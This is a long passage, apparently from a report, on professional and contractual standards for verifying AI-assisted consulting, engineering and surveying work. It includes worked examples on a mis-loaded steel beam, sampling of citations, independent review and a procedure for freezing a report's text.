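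The tax guidance is less strict than CCAB's draft about telling clients. Members should consider mentioning possible AI use in the engagement letter and disclosing actual use when they deliver the work. If a client asks for no AI at all, the member may need to discuss what the client means, since a spreadsheet package and a chatbot raise very different concerns.

### Voluntary standards for consultants

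Consultants outside any regulated profession can choose from several standards, of which ISO 9001 is the most demanding. Its 2015 edition requires a firm to plan how it will verify that a service meets the client's requirements. The firm may not release the result until those checks are complete, unless someone with the proper authority and, where applicable, the client approve an exception. It must keep evidence of the checks and a record of who authorised the release. Where it cannot verify a result afterwards, it must validate the process that produces it, which resembles certifying an AI tool. If someone finds a fault after delivery, the firm must deal with it, for example by correcting the report.

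The firm chooses its own checks, however. If its plan is for a partner to read the final draft, the partner can follow the plan and still approve a report that cites invented books. An outside certification auditor would ask for a record of the partner's approval but would be unlikely to check that the books exist. If the plan instead requires someone to open every cited source, the auditor can ask for evidence that this was done. A certificate may also cover only certain offices or services, so a client has to read its scope.

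ISO 20700, published in 2017, deals specifically with management consulting. Its recommendations, which are not requirements, cover an assignment from contract through execution to closure. It recommends that the consultant and client agree at the start on the deliverables and how the client will accept them, then evaluate the work at the end. A client could use that agreement to make source checks a condition of acceptance, but it would help little if the client merely looked over the draft, as Deloitte's client in Australia did.

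Institutes of management consulting in many countries award the title Certified Management Consultant and have codes of conduct for members. These codes typically require competence, honesty and confidentiality. A member would have to believe that a report was sound before issuing it, but the codes don't usually specify how to check a footnote. Membership is optional, so an expelled consultant can generally carry on consulting.

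A firm's internal policy can be far more exact, for instance by forbidding any AI editing after the partner's approval, and the firm can dismiss people who ignore it. Deloitte's policy in Australia would have required the team to tell the client about its AI use and to review the output. Such policies are hard to enforce when a team is working to a deadline. A client normally can't enforce a policy that is not part of the contract, and may never have seen it.

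### What clients now require

Governments have started writing AI rules into their contracts. In November 2025, soon after the Deloitte refund, the Australian government published an AI plan for its public service. Suppliers on its main panels for management advice and contract staff will have to declare any planned AI use when they quote for a job, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The government also promised standard clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI.

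The Department of Finance has updated the order forms for those panels as well. A consultant may use AI only if the agency has agreed to it. The consultant may then use only the systems the agency approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

Under these terms, Deloitte would have broken its contract by using AI to complete citations and shorten the court summary, because the client had approved AI for analysing computer code but not for those tasks. It is less clear that the requirement for quality checks would have helped, because Deloitte wrote in September 2025 that its team had reviewed AI output and corrected some of the errors. Unless the contract defines a quality check, a quick read may count as one.

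Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published model AI clauses in March 2025, before the welfare report came out but three months after the client had ordered the review. *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the government's lawyers, explains that the clauses are not a complete contract and that buyers need to choose and adapt them. One clause requires the supplier to provide records only while it is using AI to deliver the service, according to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*. The law firm suggests that buyers consider extending this duty, which seems wise because the newspaper's questions about the report came seven weeks after delivery.

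Elsewhere the rules are less suited to consulting reports. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* helps buyers find out about suppliers' AI use so that they can consider further checks or contract changes. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much federal purchasing, has proposed a clause on language models that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports that the revised version exempts models whose role is incidental to the main purpose of the purchase. A consultant who used a chatbot only to tidy footnotes could argue for that exemption, even though Deloitte used AI for this purpose, among other tasks. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* notes that the European Union's model clauses are voluntary.

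Consent clauses depend on people recognising AI when they use it. Word processors and search engines now have it built in, so a consultant who agrees not to use AI may break the promise by accident. A strict ban can also discourage junior staff from admitting they used AI, and reviewers then may not know to check that work more closely. A clause that names specific tasks is easier to follow, such as one that allows AI to suggest wording but not to supply references, figures or quotations.

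Consulting contracts commonly let a client reject a faulty deliverable and have the firm correct it, but they also need terms for how much the firm must redo when a source turns out to be invented. Replacing the footnote is easy but may leave an unsupported claim in place, as Christopher Rudge suspected had happened with Deloitte's corrections. A better clause would require the firm to re-examine every conclusion that relied on the source, list the changes and state whether it used AI to make them.

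### Whether to make a consulting standard compulsory

Contracts protect clients best when the clients can recognise poor work, and many cannot. Other people affected by a report have no contract with the firm. The benefit recipients in Australia, for example, could not reject Deloitte's report or demand a correction.

Firms have a strong reason to protect their reputations, but errors in confidential reports seldom become public. Australia may strengthen this incentive for government work. A briefing in the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes a consultation on a register of suppliers with confirmed serious underperformance, which buyers could check before awarding a contract. The proposal first covered digital suppliers, and the government has asked whether to extend it to other contracts.

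So far the Australian government has preferred contracts to new regulation. In January 2026 it responded to a Senate inquiry into consulting, which followed a scandal over PwC's misuse of confidential tax plans. The government fully agreed to only three of the 12 recommendations, according to a news article on the blog Media Dragon (2026). In its response, the Department of Finance (2026) pointed to a code of conduct for suppliers and the standard clauses that make the code part of their contracts.

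Caution about a general standard is reasonable. Auditors all give an opinion on financial statements, whereas consultants may redesign a warehouse one month and plan a merger the next. Rules broad enough to cover both projects would probably resemble ISO 9001 and leave the firm to choose its own checks. A sole consultant would also have to do much of the same paperwork as a large firm. Compulsory standards do not guarantee compliance either, as the audit deficiencies in IFIAR's inspection survey show.

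The objection about cost is weaker for accounting firms, which already run quality systems for audit. Australia's APES 320 shows that a standard can cover their other services too. Extending the same duty to rival consultancies would be fairer but would need a new regulator or a much larger role for an existing one.

A large buyer can get many of the benefits of legislation by requiring particular checks in its contracts. The case for legislation is strongest for published reports that governments use to make decisions about other people. A rule limited to those reports could require the firm to name the person who approved the final text, disclose which tasks AI performed and confirm that someone had opened every cited source. Deloitte's Final Report, part of a job that cost A$440,000, had about 140 references. Opening them all would have taken about 12 hours at five minutes each.

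## Engineering work: responsible charge, seals and independent checks

In much engineering work in the United States and Canada, a licensed engineer seals the final document and must answer for it, whereas published consulting reports have no named person with that responsibility. The engineer must also have controlled the work, which is harder when an AI system produces a whole design in one run.

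### What an engineer certifies with a seal

A seal is a physical or digital stamp with the engineer's name and usually a licence number. An engineer who seals a drawing accepts professional responsibility for it and certifies that they were in responsible charge of the work. The seal doesn't guarantee that the drawing is free of mistakes.

American states define responsible charge in their own laws, often based on a model law from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. The model definition is direct control and personal supervision of engineering work, according to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work. Oregon's administrative rule *Responsible Charge* lists tasks that show an engineer's supervision and control, including choosing the method, setting quality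 controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs and correcting errors.

These definitions concern how engineers produce a design as well as whether it is sound. When the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) revised its rule, it explained that engineers may seal only work that they had responsible charge of "through direct control and personal supervision". An engineer can therefore break the rule by sealing a stranger's design, even if the design is safe. The revision also removed the word "employee", which probably makes the rule easier to apply to work by contractors and software.

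### Taking charge of a finished AI design

Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent a one-page brief and the architect's plans for a small records office. An hour later the agent returns a full set of structural calculations and drawings. The engineer spends two days checking them, finds nothing wrong and seals them.

This would not meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge. The society expects the engineer to be active from conception to completion, and it excludes reviewing documents after they are prepared without being involved in the design. North Carolina's rule likewise covers work in progress as well as the final product, and calls for direction "throughout the development of the work". The engineer had no work in progress to change or reject during the agent's one-hour run.

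This problem arose before AI, in Case 86-02, where NSPE's ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed plans prepared by a large staff but had too many projects to review every design in detail. The chief engineer thought this was ethical because the staff were capable. The board found that the chief engineer should be involved in establishing the design concept. Confidence in an AI tool is a weaker defence than confidence in that staff, because some of them were licensed engineers with their own professional duties.

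Ordinary software offers a better argument for late review, but the argument doesn't extend to design decisions that an agent makes. Engineers have long sealed designs that rely on analysis programs, and nobody expects them to direct each internal step. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool and advises that the state's practice laws don't directly ban it. But an analysis program calculates the forces in a frame the engineer laid out, under loads the engineer chose. The agent in the example also decided where the columns go, how much weight the floors must carry and which clauses of the design code apply. Under NSPE's definition, the engineer must make such decisions personally or supervise whoever makes them.

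An engineer can keep control of those decisions by dividing the job into stages. The engineer sets the structural concept and the loads, has the agent propose a layout, changes or approves it, and only then lets the agent size the beams. An engineer who worked this way could perform most of the tasks on Oregon's list. An engineer who has set the floor loads also doesn't have to notice later that the agent got them wrong. In experiments in other fields, people relied less on faulty AI advice when they had made their own decision first.

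The timing of an engineer's involvement is an imperfect measure of control. An engineer who recalculates a finished design from the original brief may understand it better than one who glanced at five stages and approved them all. Recalculation probably protects the public better, and licensing boards may eventually accept it. For now, an engineer who relies on it risks not meeting the stricter definitions of responsible charge, and it uses up much of the time the agent saved.

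The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also require the engineer to be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI. If a program compares 50,000 possible roof trusses, a more sensible reading is that the engineer must be able to calculate the chosen truss and defend it. A literal reading could rule out the program, because nobody could repeat the search by hand. The guidelines advise engineers not to use AI on projects in which they lack established competence.

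### The NSPE ethics opinion

NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The society's newsletter, *PE Matters*, announced the opinion in September 2025.

The case concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and had relied on a supervisor's review of drafts until the supervisor's recent retirement. Engineer A therefore used AI to draft the report and a new, unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce preliminary plans and specifications.

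Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for its phrasing to make sure the tool had not copied it. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but found it otherwise satisfactory. The client also found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

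The board found the work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had reviewed the text properly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations. The board found it unethical to seal the plans without having maintained responsible charge, though using an AI tool for them was not unethical in itself. It thought AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

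The board's reasoning about control is not entirely consistent. It accepted that the report remained under Engineer A's direction and control because of the thorough review, even though that review came after the AI had written the draft. For the plans, it quoted the definition under which later review without involvement in the design does not count. The difference may be that Engineer A had monitored the site for over a year, gathered the report's source material and refined the prompts, so the AI mainly supplied wording. For the plans, the AI supplied the basic layout and technical specifications. The opinion therefore supports after-the-fact review more strongly for AI-written prose than for an AI-made design.

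The board was also inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the duty to give credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it found no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about AI use unless the contract required it, though it encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. An engineer could cite either passage, so a client who wants to know should require disclosure in the contract.

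On competence, the board pointed to the loss of the supervisor's help and did not consider Engineer A unqualified. Engineer A had lost a reviewer and started using a tool that produced more work to review. A firm could easily do the same by treating an AI drafting tool as a substitute for a senior engineer who has left.

### Guidance in Canada, Britain and elsewhere

Canadian engineers answer to provincial regulators. Engineers and Geoscientists BC published the advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has since adopted as a guideline. Under the advisory, a senior engineer who takes responsibility for a subordinate's AI-assisted work must apply the same care as if they had used the tool themselves. Where a project involves safety or environmental risks, engineers should not rely on AI output unless they understand the processes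 and reasoning behind it. This condition is reasonable if it refers to the engineering argument for the result, but hardly anyone could meet it if it refers to the inner workings of a language model.

The advisory also distinguishes "static" AI, which gives the same output for the same input, from "dynamic" AI, which changes as it learns and may need validation at each use. Chatbots fit neither category well, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even if nobody has changed it since release. A firm should therefore check each answer it intends to use, even if the model is nominally static.

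Alberta's regulator takes a simpler view in APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). Engineers should treat AI results no differently from results from software, calculators or lookup tables, and must confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. They must still authenticate the final document, which in Canada means sealing and signing it. The comparison rightly keeps responsibility with the engineer, but it could encourage too light a check. Unlike a calculator, generative AI can give different answers to the same question and can choose the numbers it uses.

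The most detailed Canadian document is the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator of engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador. Engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers, check how sensitive it is to changes in its inputs, and record the results. Because they can rarely inspect a language model fully, its output needs more human review and independent verification. They must also tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable. An engineer may use AI to optimise a structural design and then verify the result by hand against the codes, but may not issue unverified AI drawings as final. Because PEGNL regulates engineers and geoscientists, the guideline would not have covered the health workforce report that Deloitte wrote for the same province.

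British guidance is more scattered because the country has no general engineering licence. The Engineering Council regulates professional engineering titles. A working group recommended in the council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) that the council consider writing guidance on AI for practising engineers. Law firm Beale & Co reports that the Institution of Civil Engineers has no formal standard on the subject. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Guidance on ethics* (2026) reports that the council and the Royal Academy of Engineering have updated their joint ethical principles, which inform the professional institutions' codes of conduct.

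The Institution of Structural Engineers goes further in *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, which advises firms to be open with clients about how they use AI and to have senior engineers review designs. Firms should also be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects in which its errors may have gone unnoticed. Tracing projects deals directly with common-cause errors, which the auditing standards handle less clearly. The institution also notes that many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design, and it asks firms whether design by AI meets that requirement, but doesn't answer the question. Because a tool cannot hold a qualification, the firm would have to show that a competent engineer made the decisions.

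Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) takes the common position that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. The national and provincial documents differ mainly in detail and in how binding they are.

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| North Carolina's rule on seals | Binding on licensees |
| North Carolina's AI guidelines | The licensing board's advice on meeting its binding rules |
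| British Columbia's bylaws on checks and independent review | Binding on registered engineers |
| British Columbia's AI advisory | Advice on meeting the bylaws; a guideline in Ontario |
| APEGA notice, Alberta | General advice, but the practice standard on authentication still applies |
| PEGNL guideline, Newfoundland and Labrador | A guideline, but ignoring it could lead to discipline |
| Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* and AI implementation guidance | Advice |
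| NSPE ethics opinion | An interpretation of a voluntary society's code |

### The surveyors' standard

Chartered surveyors value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), has a binding standard on AI that took effect on 9 March 2026 for members and regulated firms worldwide (RICS, 2026). The standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), uses "must" for requirements and "should" for best practice that a surveyor may replace with something at least as good. Disciplinary panels will take the standard into account, and courts probably will too.

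The standard applies when AI output has a material impact on the service, such as when a surveyor relies on an AI summary in a report or on an AI recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. It does not normally apply when AI is used to tidy a paragraph. If a surveyor decides that the impact is material, they must record the decision and the reasons.

A surveyor must then judge whether the output is reliable and record that judgement in writing. The record must cover the assumptions, each area of concern and the reason for it, whether the concern could be reduced, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for using the output. Before using AI, firms must also tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. British Columbia had no explicit disclosure requirement when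 its regulator published the 2024 advisory.

The named surveyor resembles an engineer with a seal. However, RICS asks the surveyor for a reasoned decision about an existing output, whereas responsible charge requires the engineer to control the work while the engineer or the tool is producing it. The RICS approach suits a surveyor who uses AI to summarise 30 leases. It would be less suitable for designing a bridge, where errors in the concept are expensive to correct late.

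For automated or high-volume work, Pullinger and Rowlands consider it generally disproportionate to examine every output. Firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for the outputs they don't check. The standard sets no sample size. Suppose AI produces 1,000 property valuations, ten of them seriously wrong. If a surveyor checks 50 at random, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will include none of the ten. A sample of this size can help a firm find out whether a tool fails often, but it doesn't protect each client.

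### Existing defences against calculation errors

Engineers had reason to distrust polished calculations long before language models existed. If someone enters a building's details incorrectly, a structural analysis program can still print hundreds of pages of correct arithmetic. The profession developed several checks for different kinds of error.

British Columbia's guidance on documented checks recommends validating software periodically by running it on a problem with a known answer, such as a textbook exercise, or comparing its results with a hand calculation. The firm keeps a log of who ran each check, when, and what needed correction. For AI tools, Engineers and Geoscientists BC suggests also recording the make and version and testing a range of cases.

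A hand calculation of the actual design is a separate check. The engineer simplifies the structure enough to estimate the main forces on a page or two. If the program's answer is twice as large, one of the two is probably wrong. A rough estimate can reveal a misplaced decimal point or a missing floor, but not a 5% error.

The strongest check is by someone who did not produce the design. Britain's system for highway structures grew out of failures during the construction of bridges in Australia, Wales, Germany and Austria around 1970. Standards for Highways' approval standard CG 300, in a 2025 edition that has since been replaced, describes the changes the transport ministry then made. The ministry continued to examine design criteria and methods, but for the computations it required a certificate of independent check instead. Designers of all but minor structures also had to get "approval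 in principle", an agreement on the structure's type, materials and methods of analysis, before detailed design.

The amount of checking depends on the structure's category. Broadly, another engineer from the design team may check the simplest structures, in Categories 0 and 1. A separate team, which may belong to the same firm, checks Category 2. A different organisation checks Category 3, which covers the most complex or unusual structures.

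British Columbia has a similar system for structures in general. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of Structural Designs* (2023) explains the binding bylaw, which requires an independent review of every structural design, apart from exempt classes, before the engineer issues it for construction. After the concept stage, the responsible engineer assesses the risk to decide whether the reviewer may work at the same firm (Type 1) or must come from another (Type 2). The engineer must record the reasons for this choice and what they did about the reviewer's findings.

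British Columbia's independent review is a qualitative examination of a nearly complete design, and the province also requires documented checks. The reviewer considers whether the concept and details make sense but need not recalculate every beam. A firm that let AI take over the detailed checks because an independent reviewer would see the design anyway would be relying on someone who need not redo them all.

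### A beam with the wrong load

Suppose the AI agent designs a 6-metre steel beam for the records office, to support a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The floor's permanent weight is 4 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²), or about 400 kilograms per square metre. The client's brief specifies a filing room, with a further 5 kN/m² for cabinets and people. The agent misses this and uses 2.5 kN/m², a common figure for ordinary offices.

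The design code requires the engineer to multiply the permanent load by 1.35 and the load from use by 1.5 to provide a safety margin. The engineer then calculates the bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the beam. For an evenly loaded beam resting on two supports, the bending moment is the load per metre times the length squared, divided by eight. The chosen beam can resist a bending moment of 140 kilonewton-metres (kNm).

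| Step | The agent's calculation | With the correct load |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent load, with margin | 4 × 1.35 = 5.4 kN/m² | 4 × 1.35 = 5.4 kN/m² |
| Load from use, with margin | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 kN/m² | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 kN/m² |
| Load per metre of beam | 9.15 × 3 = 27.45 kN/m | 12.9 × 3 = 38.7 kN/m |
| Bending moment | 27.45 × 6² ÷ 8 = 123.5 kNm | 38.7 × 6² ÷ 8 = 174.2 kNm |
| Share of the beam's resistance | 88% | 124% |

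The beam falls well short of the code's requirements, even though every line of the agent's calculation follows from the one before and the beam appears to have spare capacity.

A wrong code clause can be just as hard to see. Suppose the engineer corrects the load and the agent chooses a stronger beam, which can resist 200 kNm. That figure comes from the clause for beams whose upper edge is held in place so that they cannot buckle sideways, but the drawings show loose floor panels that would not hold it. Under the right clause, the beam might resist only 100 kNm, less than the 174.2 kNm it needs.

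| Check | Wrong load | Wrong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the arithmetic | Misses it | Misses it |
| Test the software on a textbook beam | Misses it | Misses it |
| Enter the agent's inputs and assumptions in a second program | Misses it | Misses it |
| Calculate by hand from the agent's load sheet | Misses it | Catches it if the checker looks at the drawings and chooses the clause afresh |
| Review the design qualitatively | Catches it if the reviewer compares the room's use with the load | Catches it if the reviewer asks what holds the beam in place |
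| Start again from the brief and drawings | Should catch it | Should catch it |

The first three checks are still worth doing, because they find other faults. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026) describes one that arose without AI. CROSS, a British scheme for reporting structural and fire safety concerns, received a report of wrong data for a steel section in an analysis program. Every design that used the section could have the same error. A textbook test would reveal it only if the test used that section. A hand calculation would reveal it if the engineer took the section's properties from a printed table rather than from the program.

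### Checks that share inputs or a model

A second engineer working separately can still repeat the first engineer's mistake. If both start from the same incorrect load sheet, they will agree on the wrong bending moment, and their agreement will make the design look safer than it is. This can happen even under the British approval procedure. If the approval in principle records a filing room as an office, the designer and the checking organisation may both work from that document. The approval authority may notice the error because it examines the criteria, but someone who checks only the computations will not.

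The checker needs the client's brief, the architect's drawings and the site investigation, and should work out the loads and choose the design code clauses before seeing the designer's answers. It is also quicker for the checker and designer to compare their assumptions first than to finish both calculations and then look for the cause of a difference.

A similar problem arises when the designer and the checker use the same AI model. For Category 2 and 3 checks, the Institution of Structural Engineers advises designers to record which language model they used. The checker should not use that model or any tool built on it. Two firms' assistants could have different names but run on the same commercial model, so each firm has to find out which model its own tool uses.

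Using different models is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because different models made the same mistakes in the bookkeeping tests. If two models receive a brief in which "filing room" appears only once, in a note on page 40, both may overlook it. A person who reads the brief alongside the drawings is a more independent check than a third model working from the same summary.

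The institution also advises against using a language model as the independent checker on simpler structures. Designers may use one to look for omissions or inconsistencies in their own work, but a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check what they issue for review.

### How well models calculate

According to the structural engineers' guidance, language models cannot calculate reliably. It recommends asking them for the method, with clause and equation numbers, and doing the calculation separately. It also advises engineers to keep the design code at hand because models sometimes invent equations. By contrast, Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* lists repetitive calculations among the tasks AI can do.

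The evidence in the British guidance is weak and old. The institution asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4, how reliable language models are at calculation, then verified and edited the answer in June 2025. A model's description of its own abilities is a poor substitute for testing it on engineering problems, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Many current tools write and run code for arithmetic, which greatly reduces the risk of calculation errors. A firm that banned AI calculations because of this answer might be giving up a useful tool.

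The agent multiplied correctly but chose the wrong load for the beam, so better arithmetic would not have corrected the error. The accounting tests from 2026 suggest a similar problem, but they don't establish an error rate for structural design, which has different documents and rules.

A firm can get more useful figures from its own completed projects. It could give a tool 40 old briefs and drawings, have it produce the loads, clauses and final sizes, and mark each separately against the checked designs. Some cases should include a changed room use or two drawings that disagree. A single score for the final answer would not show whether the tool made arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, or misread the brief.

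### Few confirmed engineering cases

Few cases of AI errors in engineering, environmental or planning reports have been publicly confirmed, and few disciplinary findings identify AI as the cause. None is as well documented publicly as the case of Deloitte's Australian report. The NSPE opinion is useful as ethical analysis, but it names no engineer, client or site that an outsider could investigate.

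This is weak evidence that such errors are rare. The wrongly designed beam, for example, would probably stand for years. Without the code's safety margins, the full floor load of 9 kN/m² produces a bending moment of 121.5 kNm, which is still below the beam's capacity of 140 kNm. The mistake has used up most of the safety margin, but nobody working in the filing room would notice. It might be discovered only if someone recalculated the beam for a renovation, or if heavier cabinets, corrosion or poor workmanship used up the rest.

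Errors that engineers find before construction usually stay within the project team, which issues a corrected drawing. Calculations tend to remain in the firm's files or with the permit office. Outsiders can check environmental and planning reports more easily because authorities often publish them and the reports cite other research. An invented reference is therefore more likely to become public than a wrong load in a calculation.

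Reporting schemes help engineers learn from mistakes, but they are not designed to count AI errors. CROSS takes reports in confidence and publishes them anonymously, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers, which helps run it. This encourages people to come forward, but readers can't look up the firm or its tools. In the Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS*, poor quality assurance and checking is a recurring theme across more than 1,000 reports published over 20 years. Most of that period predates generative AI, so firms are adding it to checks that were often already inadequate.

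Disciplinary proceedings may not reveal the cause of an error either. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, handles complaints about AI like any others, so a panel could find an engineer's work unskilled without establishing who or what chose the wrong load. This is easier to establish in Newfoundland and Labrador, where the regulator's committee will consider evidence of how the engineer vetted the AI tool, verified its output and disclosed its use.

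## Checking an AI-drafted report before release

A consulting report is harder to check than an engineering calculation, which a checker can repeat from the start. The report mixes figures, citations, interviews and argument, and the team may have used AI on any of them. Suppose a firm has written a 90-page report advising a bank to close twelve branches. The team used AI to find some of the sources, condense interview notes and tidy the text. The AI invented three of the report's 200 references, and nobody at the firm knows.

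Professional guidance covers some of the checks in the following procedure, and experiments support others. The rest are proposals based on reasoning.

| Step | What the firm does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record AI use | The preparer lists each task AI did and the parts of the report it touched | Guidance, and a binding rule for surveyors when the effect is material |
| 2. List the expected content | The reviewer writes down what the report should contain before opening it | Guidance and experiments favour forming a view first; using a written list to find omissions is a proposal |
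| 3. Trace the claims | A person opens a source for every factual claim | Guidance; copying out the supporting passage is a proposal |
| 4. Recompute the figures | A person recalculates them outside the model, from the client's data | Guidance, mainly for engineers |
| 5. Look for omissions | The reviewer compares the report with the list from step 2 | Proposal |
| 6. Freeze the text | The firm locks the reviewed version and rechecks every later change | Experiments show the danger; the lock is a proposal |

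### From the AI record to the list of omissions

The record should name the tasks AI did, because people may not think of small jobs as AI writing. For example, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2025), Deloitte Canada denied using AI to write its Newfoundland health report but had used it for some citations. For the bank's report, a useful entry would be "AI suggested references 41 to 100 and shortened the executive summary". The reviewer would then know to check those references for invented sources and the summary for lost detail.

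The reviewer next writes the list of expected content, using the client's brief and their own experience. For branch closures, the list might include the cost of leaving each lease early, redundancy pay, the distance to the next branch, the likely loss of deposits, and alternatives such as shorter opening hours. If the draft leaves out the leases, the reviewer will notice when checking it against the list.

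Checking an AI summary against a list won't reveal a missing fact that the reviewer had no reason to expect. Suppose a branch manager mentioned in an interview that a developer was building 900 homes nearby, and the summary left this out. Only someone who read the interview notes would notice. The reviewer should read the original notes for the interviews that matter most to the recommendation.

The checker traces the claims by going through the report sentence by sentence, since a false statement may have no reference. Hearn (2026), in *Using AI with confidence*, advises accountants to check every technical claim against a trusted source and to treat AI as a starting point for research. If a claim has no source, the firm should find one, remove the claim, or label it as the firm's own judgement.

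Finding a reference in a catalogue is only the first step in checking it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, sort false legal citations into five kinds: a case that doesn't exist, a reference that leads to a different case, a wrong page, an inexact quotation, and a real case that does not support the point. A database lookup can reveal the first two, but the checker needs the text of the source for the other three. Likewise, when the bank's report cites a market study for a fall in branch visits, the checker opens the study, finds the figure, and confirms that it covers the right country, years and type of customer. Copying the passage into a working file lets a second person confirm it in a minute or two.

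The figures need a separate check. Suppose the report gives a saving of £3.6 million a year. A person should take each branch's costs from the bank's own ledger and add them up in a spreadsheet, because adding up the numbers in the draft would only test the arithmetic. Even if the AI tool used a program for its calculations, the tool may have given the program the wrong inputs. The checker should also confirm that the figure is the same throughout the report, since the executive summary may give £3.9 million.

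### Freezing the text

When the reviewer approves the report, the firm saves that version as a locked file. Anyone who changes the report afterwards works on a copy. Ordinary comparison software then lists every difference between the copy and the locked file, and a person reads each one. The comparison has to include footnotes, tables and text boxes, and it should use the PDF that the client will receive.

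Formatting is safest with a template or a fixed script, which can change the style without regenerating the text. If someone uses a language model instead, the firm treats the result as a new draft until someone has compared it with the earlier version. Even the best models Laban and colleagues tested corrupted documents over a long series of edits.

Retraction Watch (2026) reports a case in which a locked file might have helped. A researcher published a paper containing false references. She said that she kept her real sources in a reference manager, but that each time she used AI to refine the draft, it added invented ones. She deleted some and kept others to verify later, then accidentally submitted the wrong version. Neither she nor the journal's reviewers caught the mistake before publication. Comparing the draft with a checked version would have shown every new reference, and keeping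 a single locked file would have made the wrong version harder to send.

### What a sample of references can miss

A manager short of time might look up 20 of the bank report's 200 references, chosen at random. The manager would miss all three invented references if they were among the other 180, and the chance of that is (180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198), or about 73%.

| References checked | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Chance of finding all three |
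|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 58% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 126 | 95% | 25% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that a lookup always exposes an invented reference. A manager who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one invented reference has to check 126 references, or 63% of the total. Finding one is useful only if the manager then checks the rest. The manager also doesn't know how many are invented. If there were only one, a 95% chance of finding it would take 190 lookups.

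Sampling works much better when errors are common. If the model had invented 60 of the 200 references, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. A small sample can therefore show that a tool fails often, but it cannot rule out a few serious errors in a particular report.

The number of errors left after a check depends on three things:

errors that escape = items × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

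The bank's report has 200 references with an error rate of 1.5%. If a reviewer checks them all and catches 80% of the false ones, an average of 200 × 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.6 errors will remain. If the reviewer checks only a random 20, without mistakes, they will catch an average of 10% of the errors in the report, and 2.7 will remain. A better model might halve the error rate, but if the team then cited twice as many sources, the same number of errors would remain at the same detection rate.

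The calculation suggests that a firm should check every item when a single error could do harm, and check only a sample when it wants to know whether a process is working.

| Check every item | A sample can be enough |
|---|---|
| Factual claims and the sources behind them | A second person's recheck of claims that someone has already traced |
| Quotations, laws and court cases | Tables that a tested script copied from one data file |
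| Figures behind a finding, and figures in the summary | Repeated, low-risk calculations that use one tested formula |
| Everything on the list of expected content | AI labels on thousands of similar records, if no single label matters much |
| Every change after the freeze | Spelling and layout, once the comparison shows that the content is unchanged |

Pullinger and Rowlands allow surveyors to check random samples, which would suit a job with thousands of AI labels, but a report with 200 references is small enough to check in full.

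### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer reduces the number of errors that escape, but helps less if both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose each catches 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, the same as with one reviewer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. For two reviewers who miss the same share of errors, *p*:

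share that both miss = *p*² + correlation × *p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. If *p* is 20%, the share of errors that escapes is 4% plus 16% times the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 would double it from 4% to 8%.

The share can also fall below 4% if each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses. A firm can encourage this by giving them different tasks and materials. One might trace claims to their sources while the other starts from the client's brief and looks for omissions. Two people who read the finished draft from beginning to end are more likely to overlook the same things.

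### Citation-matching software

The simplest automated checkers extract each reference from a document and search for it in publication databases. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the median lookup across three databases took 1.2 seconds, so 200 references would take about four minutes.

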